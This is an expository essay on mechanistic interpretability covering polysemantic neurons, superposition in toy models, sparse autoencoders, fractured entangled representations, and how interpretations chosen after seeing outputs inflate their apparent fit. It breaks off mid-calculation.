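# Entangled features and interpretations chosen after seeing the answer

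## What a feature is, and what it means to choose its interpretation afterwards

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots, produces the outputs it does. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers record the numbers that the network computes between input and output and try to work out what those numbers represent. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to propose a meaning for an internal part and then find out whether they were right.

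That last step is difficult because networks often store several unrelated pieces of information in the same internal part, so the part has more than one sensible interpretation. Researchers also often choose an interpretation after they have seen what the network did, so their choice will tend to fit what they saw whether or not it describes the computation.

### Activations, neurons and features

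Each layer of a network takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A unit that produces one such number is a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. The activations of all the neurons in a layer for one input form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and test the network's response to any input.

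Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works for some neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation and, as far as they could tell, to little else. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these had something in common, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to make it excite the neuron more. This produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

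Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. The connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them combines 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine one by one.

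If single neurons are poor units, combinations of neurons may be better. A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of neurons, and its value is the sum of each neuron's activation times its weight. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the direction (0.8, −0.6) has the value 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. If the first direction stands for "cat" and the second for "car", the input contains a cat and no car, though you couldn't tell that from either neuron alone.

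"Cat" and "car" are features in this example, but the word "feature" has no settled definition. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, in practice a direction. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, require features to be units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not people have a word for them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the presence of a concept and causally matters to it. For most purposes, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and the representation is usually taken to be a direction.

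The causal half of the Barez definition matters because a researcher may be able to read a property off a direction that the network never uses. Even a direction that the network does use may be one of several. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in chatbots. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other undiscovered structures may also drive refusal.

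### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the feature directions in advance, and there may be more of them than neurons, since a network can give features overlapping directions (superposition). The most common tool for finding candidates is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second model that researchers train on the activations of the first. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied it to language models at about the same time. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

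x ≈ x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector that the network produced for one input and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly direction i is present, and b is a constant offset. One unit of the dictionary, that is, one pair of fᵢ and dᵢ, is a latent. The SAE computes the strengths with

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

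where Wₑ is a learned matrix, bₑ a learned offset, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrix, the offsets and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a large collection of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. The researchers choose a positive number λ to balance the two terms. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient training can't use it. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or increasing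 sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely.

The loss has no term for meaning, words or the network's output. A latent is a direction that helps to rebuild activations with few latents active at once, and whether it matches a feature of the network is an open question in each case. Bricken and colleagues point out that because training ignored each direction's effects on the network's output, those effects can be used to check any interpretation of the latent. They were agnostic about whether networks really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the first view.

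### From activations to an explanation

An SAE produces numbered directions, so somebody has to decide what latent 2,817 stands for. Researchers usually run a large body of text or images through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the latent, and write a short description, called a label, of what the top inputs have in common. Language models now write many of the labels from the same sorted lists. To explain what the network did on a given prompt, a researcher finds which latents were active, traces how they influenced one another and the output, and describes the process using their labels. Barez and colleagues describe tools that draw this process as a graph for a single prompt.

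A researcher first chooses an interpretation when labeling a latent. Suppose the top twenty texts for a latent are all contract clauses containing the word "shall". The labels "legal prose", "obligation" and "the word *shall*" fit these texts equally well, but they imply different predictions about whether the latent would activate on a poem containing "shall". The researcher chooses again when explaining an output. Many latents are active on any prompt, and the researcher, who has already seen the output, notices the ones whose labels fit it.

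Some recent procedures add a second step that tests candidate labels on new inputs. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an automated agent that considers several labels for a unit. For each label, it constructs twelve inputs that should activate the unit and twelve matched inputs that should not, runs them, and scores the label on seven measures. If labels with different meanings have comparable support, the agent reports them all and classifies the unit as polysemantic. This is clearly better than stopping at the first label that fits. But the classification may be wrong, because a tie can also mean that the 24 inputs were too few or too similar to distinguish a right label from a wrong one.

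### Two senses of "post-hoc"

Critics often call explanations like these post-hoc, a term that covers two different complaints. The older sense comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton contrasts transparency, where a person can follow how a model works, with post-hoc interpretation, where the model stays opaque and somebody extracts useful information from it afterwards. Post-hoc methods include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision, and written justifications from a second model. Lipton saw an advantage in these methods because they don't require giving up predictive performance. He also warned that optimising explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones.

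The second sense is the one that matters for entangled features. It is post-hoc selection, in which a person chooses the interpretation after learning the answer it is supposed to explain. An explanation can be post-hoc in Lipton's sense without involving post-hoc selection.

Suppose a network has been trained to classify photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and a researcher suspects that one latent responds to white gills. Before running the network on a photograph taken from below, she predicts in writing that the latent will be active and that switching it off will lower the score for "poisonous". Her explanation is post-hoc in Lipton's sense because the network was already trained, but she chose her interpretation before seeing the output, and both predictions could have failed. Her colleague runs the photograph first, sees "poisonous", then looks through the forty active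 latents and chooses one labelled "decay". If the output had been "edible", he could probably have chosen one labelled "button mushrooms" from the same forty.

An analyst can also choose an interpretation after seeing the answer even when nothing in the model is hidden, as in a linear model. Lipton mentions that the association between vaccination and flu risk in such a model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy. An analyst could try several sets of variables and keep the one that gives the expected sign.

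### Circuits and interventions

Some explanations concern a whole circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers can test a component by ablating it, which means removing its contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, and seeing whether the behaviour suffers. They can also patch it, which means replacing its activation with the value it had on another input. For example, if putting a component's activation from a sentence about Paris into the run on a sentence about Rome changes the answer from Italy to France, the component carries information that matters to the answer.

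Both are interventions, and they provide evidence that a part affects the output, which a list of top examples cannot. They do not determine what the part means. The patched component might carry "Paris", "France" or "a capital in western Europe", and the change of answer is compatible with all of these.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

It is still reasonable to look at the examples before forming a hypothesis. Empirical research has long distinguished exploratory from confirmatory work. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for work on algorithms that select and tune other algorithms, describes exploratory research as starting without a set hypothesis and aiming to discover questions worth testing, whereas confirmatory research starts from a hypothesis and aims to confirm or disprove it. In exploratory work a researcher may study top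 examples, try ten labels and follow a hunch. Most of what we know about the insides of networks began that way. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticize the field's reliance on intuition and attractive pictures, but they still want researchers to start from intuition. They object to stopping there, without a hypothesis that some observation could refute.

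The two kinds of work go wrong when they use the same data. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of internal representations in language models, keeps them separate. The researchers froze their predictors and thresholds, ran the main test once on 293 pairs they had set aside, and recorded a failure on three contrasts. They then explored separate data and formed a more specific hypothesis. The paper presents it only as a hypothesis because testing it would require a new study with fresh data, which nobody has begun. If the paper had presented it as a finding, readers would have had no way to tell that it was formed after the main test.

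Olah and colleagues tested their interpretation of the curve neurons with more than the images that activated them most. They drew synthetic curves and checked that the neurons fired near the expected orientation and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated the images, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. They also read the weights feeding the neurons, then set weights by hand to build a curve detector that behaved much like the original. Even so, they acknowledged that the neurons might fire for something else in rare cases. Hardly any label in a dictionary of thousands of features is tested this thoroughly. Curves are also an easy case, since anyone can draw one and say in advance how a curve detector should respond.

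Most interpretations of a latent or a circuit rest on much less evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of networks are statistical inferences, that several incompatible ones can fit the same network equally well, and that researchers should therefore test each against explicit alternatives. If that is right, an interpretation that fits well and sounds natural still needs further support before it counts as evidence about the network.

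## Why networks entangle features

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it gives the features overlapping directions and they interfere with one another. Researchers have reproduced this in models small enough to check every number. But networks also mix features when they have enough neurons to keep them separate, apparently because of the initial weights and the course training took. This second kind of mixing may have no pattern that a person would recognise, unlike superposition, whose geometry people can work out on paper, so it is harder to say when an interpretation is wrong.

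### A network whose features are known

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of not knowing a network's features by building a small network and choosing the features themselves. The input is a list x of n numbers, each of which is a feature. A feature is zero (absent) with probability S, called the sparsity, and active with probability 1 − S, when it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Most features of language are probably very sparse, since few words in ordinary text refer to, say, Martin Luther King.

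The network compresses the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction that feature i gets in the m-dimensional space. Wᵀ is the same matrix turned on its side, so the same directions serve for writing and for reading. To read feature i, the network takes the value of h along Wᵢ (the dot product of the two), adds a constant bᵢ called the bias, and applies the ReLU. Training looks for the W and b that make this loss smallest:

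L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how much an error on that feature counts. It represents the fact that some features are more useful than others. For example, detecting floppy ears helps a dog breed classifier more than detecting most other features.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference, which comes from every other active feature whose direction isn't at right angles to Wᵢ. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than m features must have some interference.

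Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from entangling features. Its loss behaves like a sum of two parts, Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² for features it fails to represent and Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)² for interference, and the best solution is to keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. If an absent feature's readout is −0.3, the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value. A negative bias can do the same for small positive interference by pushing it below zero.

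### Dedicated, shared or dropped

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The features have opposite directions, 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.7, then h is 0.7 and the readouts are 0.7 and 0. If only the second is active, with the same value, h is −0.7 and the readouts are 0 and 0.7. One number can represent both features without error as long as they are never active together. If both have the value 1, h is 0 and so are both readouts.

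Whether sharing is better than dropping a feature depends on how often the two features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. A network that drops the second feature can at best output its average value, p/2, every time, and the expected loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). A network that puts the two features in opposite directions makes errors only when both are active. Each readout is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. The loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p², so sharing has the lower loss when features are rare enough, specifically when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is about 57% for two equally important features and 16% when the second is a tenth as important as the first. At 5% activity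 and equal importance, the loss from sharing is about a nineteenth of the loss from dropping.

Elhage and colleagues compared formulas of this kind with trained networks, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and its activity from 100% down to 1%. The trained networks also fell into three regions with fairly sharp boundaries. The second feature had its own dimension in one region, shared a dimension in another and was missing in the third. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. A network trained at 80% sparsity kept four features, as two opposite pairs, and one trained at 90% kept all five, in a pentagon.

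Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, and their comments appear with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood found that the boundaries between the regions look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found another arrangement that appears when both features are important and often active. In it, both features get nearly the same direction, so the network can't represent them separately.

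### Five features in a plane

The pentagon shows how interference affects someone trying to read the network. In this example, five feature directions lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447, and every bias is −0.447. (Training may not settle on exactly these numbers, since the features in the toy data take all values between 0 and 1, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.) The dot product of a direction with itself is 1.447. With either neighbour it is 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, and with either of the two farther directions it is 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171.

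The network stores five features in two numbers, but it can recover feature 1 exactly when that feature alone is active with value 1. The readout for feature 1 is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two get −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU turns into zero.

Now suppose features 1 and 3, which lie 144 degrees apart, are both active with value 1. The readout of feature 1 is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, and feature 3 gives the same result, so both active features are read as zero. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and receives interference from both, so its readout is 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447.

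| Features active | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, at value 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at value 1 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, both at value 1 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, at value 0.618 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows agree because their activation vectors are identical. Directions 1 and 3 add up to exactly 0.618 times direction 2, so no readout of h can distinguish features 1 and 3 together from a fairly weak feature 2. If a researcher has already seen the network's output and knows that it would make sense if features 1 and 3 were present, they can choose that reading, and nothing in the activation will contradict it.

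The network can tolerate such collisions because they are rare when features are sparse. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 77.4% of inputs have no active feature, 20.4% have exactly one, and 2.3% have two or more. If each were active 50% of the time, two or more would be active on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would be useless. Even at 5%, about one in ten inputs with any active feature has more than one. A researcher who tests an interpretation only on inputs with a single active feature will miss all of these.

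Real features tend to occur in groups, as fur, ears and eyes do, so independence is a generous assumption. When Elhage and colleagues made features correlated, the trained networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles and features that never occur together in opposite directions, which keeps the worst interference away from the most common inputs. But when there wasn't enough room for a correlated pair, the network represented only their sum and lost the difference between them. There is then no fact about which of the two features the direction stands for, and a label naming either would be accurate on most inputs.

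### How much overlap is unavoidable

Real networks have thousands of dimensions, where there is far more room for directions that are nearly at right angles. A result called the Welch bound gives the least overlap that n directions in m dimensions can have. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, state it for the largest overlap between any two directions of length one:

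max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The same expression is a lower bound on the root-mean-square overlap. The n × n table of dot products has 1s on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at n²/m, when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of n and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries shows that the mean squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

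For 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the bound is √(3,100/319,900), or about 0.098, which is an angle of just over 84 degrees. Doubling the number of features to 6,400 raises the bound only to 0.099, because it approaches but never exceeds 1/√m, which is 0.1 here. So average overlap hardly limits how many features a network can store. The main limit is how many are active at the same time. If ten other features are active, each at value 1 and with overlaps of random sign, the typical interference on a readout is about √10 × 0.098 = 0.31. With a hundred active, it is about 0.98, which is about as large as a real signal.

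Ivanitskiy and colleagues turn this into theorems for a simplified version of the toy model, where each feature is either on or off and the readout only has to identify which are on. If features switch on at random and the directions are close to evenly spread, recovery succeeds with high probability for up to roughly m/log n active features. If recovery has to succeed for every possible combination, the limit falls to about √m, even for directions whose overlaps are all equal and as small as the bound allows. With m = 10,000 dimensions and n = 320,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 790 and 100 active features. Between them, the readout is correct for nearly all combinations but fails for a few, which a test on randomly chosen inputs would seldom include.

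Another example uses colours. If red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart in a plane, a dark red lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two-thirds each of green and blue. Limiting each colour to two of the three components removes the ambiguity, because it rules out the salmon. The same limit wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the pentagon, where one of the competing readings has one active feature and the other has two. Sparsity makes some readings more likely than others, but whether it leaves only one depends on how the directions are arranged.

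### Which features get the room

If room is scarce, some features must get more of it than others. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. The value is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon, and 0 for a feature the network has dropped. In the pentagon the five shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

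Scherlis and colleagues (2022) explain polysemanticity using a similar quantity, which they call capacity. As *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, features receive capacity according to how much each reduces the loss. The most important features get dimensions of their own, some of the least important get none, and the rest share dimensions. Features share only where extra capacity would not reduce the loss further, so on this view polysemanticity is the efficient way to allocate limited capacity.

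A feature's frequency also affects its share. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in the pentagon rarer, the other four moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than they were, the best arrangement changed to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar effect in a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. They trained it on sequences with twelve features, gave it an internal vector of only four dimensions, and measured each feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other. Features that were scarce in the training data overlapped more than the others, and the gap closed as the researchers added data. The Welch bound implies that at least one of the twelve must have an overlap of 0.43 or more. The average for the ordinary features in the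 trained networks was about 0.8, so these networks were far from the even spacing that the theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues require.

Li and colleagues then trained language models of about a billion parameters on clean web text mixed with text from the forum 4chan, whose share ranged from zero to a quarter of the total. They tested for a representation of toxicity with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Average probe accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 points higher in the model trained on the most 4chan text. This fits the idea that rare concepts get worse representations, but the evidence is indirect, because a probe can become more accurate when the signal for toxicity is stronger, even if toxicity's direction overlaps with others as much as before. If the idea holds in large models, interpretations of concepts the network rarely saw in training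 most need checking.

### When the network also computes

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute with features, not just store and retrieve them. It used 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. When the features were dense, every neuron represented one feature, and the remaining features went unrepresented. As sparsity rose, a few neurons became polysemantic, starting with those for unimportant features, and eventually all of them did. Many of the polysemantic neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron would almost all come from its primary feature, and the others would show up only among the weaker ones, so anyone who labels the neuron from its top examples could miss them.

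A single neuron in these networks can be misleading when studied alone. Suppose a neuron combines feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and the next layer multiplies the result by ½ to recover A and by 2 to recover B. Feature B then barely disturbs the readout of A, but A swamps the readout of B. Elhage and colleagues found a second neuron that suppresses the readout of B whenever A would disturb it. To someone who doesn't know about this interference, the second neuron looks like a detector for A that suppresses B for no clear reason.

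### Mixing without a shortage of room

A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has a dimension for each. In the earlier cat and car example, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues argue that neurons are special directions only where the architecture makes them so, for instance by applying a ReLU to each neuron separately. Elsewhere, rotating the activation space and adjusting the next layer to match would change the neurons completely without changing the network's behavior. This mixing isn't a problem for researchers who look for directions instead of neurons.

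Accidents at the start of training can also mix features. Zhao and colleagues describe an argument by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that much polysemanticity is incidental. Training begins from random weights, so by chance some neuron will lean towards two unrelated features. Lecomte and colleagues show mathematically that a constant fraction of these collisions can survive as polysemantic neurons, even when the network has more neurons than features. They name regularisation (a penalty on large weights or activations) and noise among the causes. The birthday problem illustrates why extra neurons don't prevent collisions. If each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features (4,950/1,000) will share a neuron on average, and the chance of no collision is under 1%.

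The capacity account and the incidental account imply different remedies. If neurons are polysemantic because the network has too few of them for its features, a wider network should have fewer polysemantic neurons for the same set of features. If they are polysemantic because of early collisions that training never undid, widening the network helps much less than changing how training starts or what it penalises. Both accounts could easily be true of the same network. Elhage and colleagues list as an open question whether superposition would disappear, stay constant or increase in a large enough network.

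### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more vivid case of entanglement without a shortage of room. The case starts with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returned the pixel's colour. Visitors saw fifteen pictures and picked the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made altered copies of the chosen networks for the next round, sometimes adding a neuron or a connection. The site set no target, so visitors followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

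Kumar and colleagues compared the evolved network that draws the skull with one trained to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error. They first rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that computes the same function. Then they trained a network with the same layers and activation functions from random weights for 100,000 steps, until its picture looked the same. They also did this for a butterfly and an apple. Since the evolved solution fits in this architecture, a lack of capacity can't explain why the trained network learned a different solution.

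These networks have an unusual advantage for interpretation because their only input is a position in the picture. One can compute a neuron's activation at every position and display the result as an image, which shows the neuron's complete behaviour. This is impossible for a language model's neurons because nobody can run every possible text.

In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Single neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct images. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular, finely striped patterns, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the output layer. The apple networks differ in the same way. The evolved one builds the stem and the body separately, then combines them, while the trained one mixes them throughout.

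The researchers then changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved networks, changing some single weights opens the skull's mouth, makes one eye wink, or swings the apple's stem around. In the trained networks, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry. When changing a weight altered the apple's size, it altered the stem too. Kumar and colleagues chose to show sweeps that made each network look best while still being typical, and they published all the others so that readers can check.

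Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation." It is fractured because information about one thing, such as what half a skull looks like, is stored in separate, redundant pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. Fracture creates a problem for interpretation that superposition doesn't. Someone who correctly identifies how the network draws the left eye has learned nothing about how it draws the right one, though they might naturally label what they found "the eye neuron."

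The trained network might be just as tidy in some other set of directions, as in the cat and car example. Kumar and colleagues tried the directions along which the activations vary most and found slightly more order, but far less than in the evolved network. They also changed weights along random directions, a comparison that doesn't depend on any choice of axes, and the trained network still produced meaningless distortions. These results make it unlikely that a rotation is hiding the order. They are weaker evidence against superposition, because a rotation provides only as many directions as there are neurons, so it can't separate a larger number of overlapping features.

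The comparison also can't show what caused the difference. People chose the evolved pictures over many generations, and they tend to prefer pictures whose variations also look good, so networks that respond to small changes in an orderly way had an advantage. The trained network wasn't selected this way. The evolved network also started small and grew, and it acquired symmetry long before it looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues discuss these differences and think the lack of a fixed goal may matter most. They cite Woolley and Stanley (2011), in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when it was given a fixed target picture.

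Much of the evidence is visual. Symmetry is a fair test because anybody can fold an image in half and compare the sides, but "mouth" and "wink" are descriptions by people who already knew the picture was a skull. The contrast between the networks is so large that this prior knowledge probably doesn't change the conclusion, but it would matter in a closer case.

### From drawings to language models

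Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis, and say that other training methods, other architectures or more data might reduce the problem. Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same kind of sum wrong all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator from March 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's. Kumar and colleagues read such results as signs that the model has separate procedures for what should be one skill.

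That reading is possible, but the same errors could come from a single adding procedure that sometimes receives the wrong numbers, and three trials per question are very few. GPT-4 gets the chicken question right, and Kumar and colleagues reasonably point out that it might still be fractured inside, as the trained skull network is despite its perfect picture. But if errors support the hypothesis and correct answers don't count against it, behaviour alone can't test it. Studies of what happens inside networks are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained on the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules for particular positions, and that Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly through a rule of thumb about rough sizes. These studies show that networks can do a unified task with a collection of partial methods, but not how common this is.

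Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemanticity are probably consequences of fractured and entangled circuitry, which reverses the usual order of explanation. The toy models are evidence against this as a general claim, because the pentagon is close to the best possible solution for its loss, and a network with only two dimensions needs something like it however it is trained. The skull shows that entanglement can also arise when the network doesn't need it. It is unknown how much of the mixing in a large language model comes from each cause.

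### Doubts about directions

All the mathematics above assumes that features are directions. Elhage and colleagues defend this as a natural choice for networks made mostly of linear operations, but note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention recent findings of interpretable features with a more complicated shape than a single direction. A method that looks for single directions might split such a feature into several fragments, which researchers could then label separately.

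Multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number can change their content as well as its strength. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's activations from a picture of a cougar, and the network classified it as a cheetah. This shouldn't happen if direction carries the meaning and length only sets its strength. Something similar happens in the pentagon. When feature 1 is active at value 1, only feature 1 appears in the readout. Doubling the activation vector makes the two neighbours appear as well, each at 0.447, because the interference doubles while the bias stays the same. So when a researcher tests a direction by adding a large multiple of it and watching the output, some of the effect may come from features they didn't mean to change.

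Black and colleagues propose looking at regions of activation space instead. In a ReLU network, each combination of on and off neurons defines a region, called a polytope, within which the network is exactly linear. A direction can have a stable meaning inside one region and a different meaning elsewhere. This is mathematically correct, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they concede that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions. They still think the directions view is substantially right but needs limits on where it applies. The cougar example gives this view some support, since a cheetah is also a big cat.

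### From toy models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues write of their results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guess that superposition itself and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons will probably carry over, but that the neat geometry may not. For evidence from real networks, Ivanitskiy and colleagues point to word embeddings, in which the vector for "tie" is approximately a sum of components for clothing and for the results of competitions. They also point to the results of sparse autoencoders on language models, though the strength of that evidence depends on how well latents match features.

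Elhage and colleagues support their model mainly by arguing that it agrees with earlier observations. In InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons than early ones. In the toy model, polysemanticity rises with sparsity, and the complex features of later layers, such as a floppy ear, are presumably rarer than simple edges. In language models, however, the first layers seem to be especially polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), as reported by Zhao and colleagues, found many features in superposition in early layers and dedicated neurons in middle ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest that early layers may have to distinguish uses of the same word, such as "die" in English and in German, and that the features for doing so would be very rare.

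Both explanations are plausible, but both came after the observation and depend on how sparse the features are, which nobody had measured. Elhage and colleagues list estimating this sparsity in a real model as an open question. Until someone can do that in advance, the theory can explain either a rise or a fall in polysemanticity with depth.

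## How choosing an interpretation after seeing the data inflates its fit

A dictionary of SAE latents is so large that a search for almost any concept will turn up a latent that seems to match it, even when none of them has anything to do with the concept. Entangled features produce another kind of false match, in which the latent responds to the concept but also to something missing from the researcher's data. Testing the latent on new examples of the same kind will reveal a chance match but not an entangled one, because the new examples will be missing the same thing.

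### The best of 73,728 meaningless latents

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 73,728 latents, a size within the range that Bricken and colleagues trained, and none of the latents has anything to do with gratitude. The researcher collects 100 short texts, marks which ones express gratitude, and computes the correlation between each latent's activation and those marks. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

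The correlations will still differ from zero by chance. For n inputs, they roughly follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.1 here. The usual 5% test accepts any correlation more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, so above 0.196 or below −0.196. Each meaningless latent has a 5% chance of passing, so about 3,700 of the 73,728 will pass.

The researcher will naturally look at the best one. The chance that a normal variable lands more than z standard deviations from zero shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). With M independent candidates, about one should land beyond the z at which M × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which is z = √(2 ln M). Dividing by √n turns this back into a correlation:

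r_best ≈ √(2 ln M / n) = √(2 × 11.21 / 100) ≈ 0.47

This estimate is slightly too high, for two reasons. First, the true chance of landing beyond z is smaller than e^(−z²/2) by a factor that grows with z. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives a more accurate result, that n × r² for the best candidate is close to 2 ln M − ln ln M, which gives a correlation of 0.45. Second, a correlation can't exceed 1, while a normal variable has no upper limit, so large correlations are rarer than the normal curve implies. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) shows that r² for unrelated normal variables exactly follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, which gives a typical best correlation of about 0.43.

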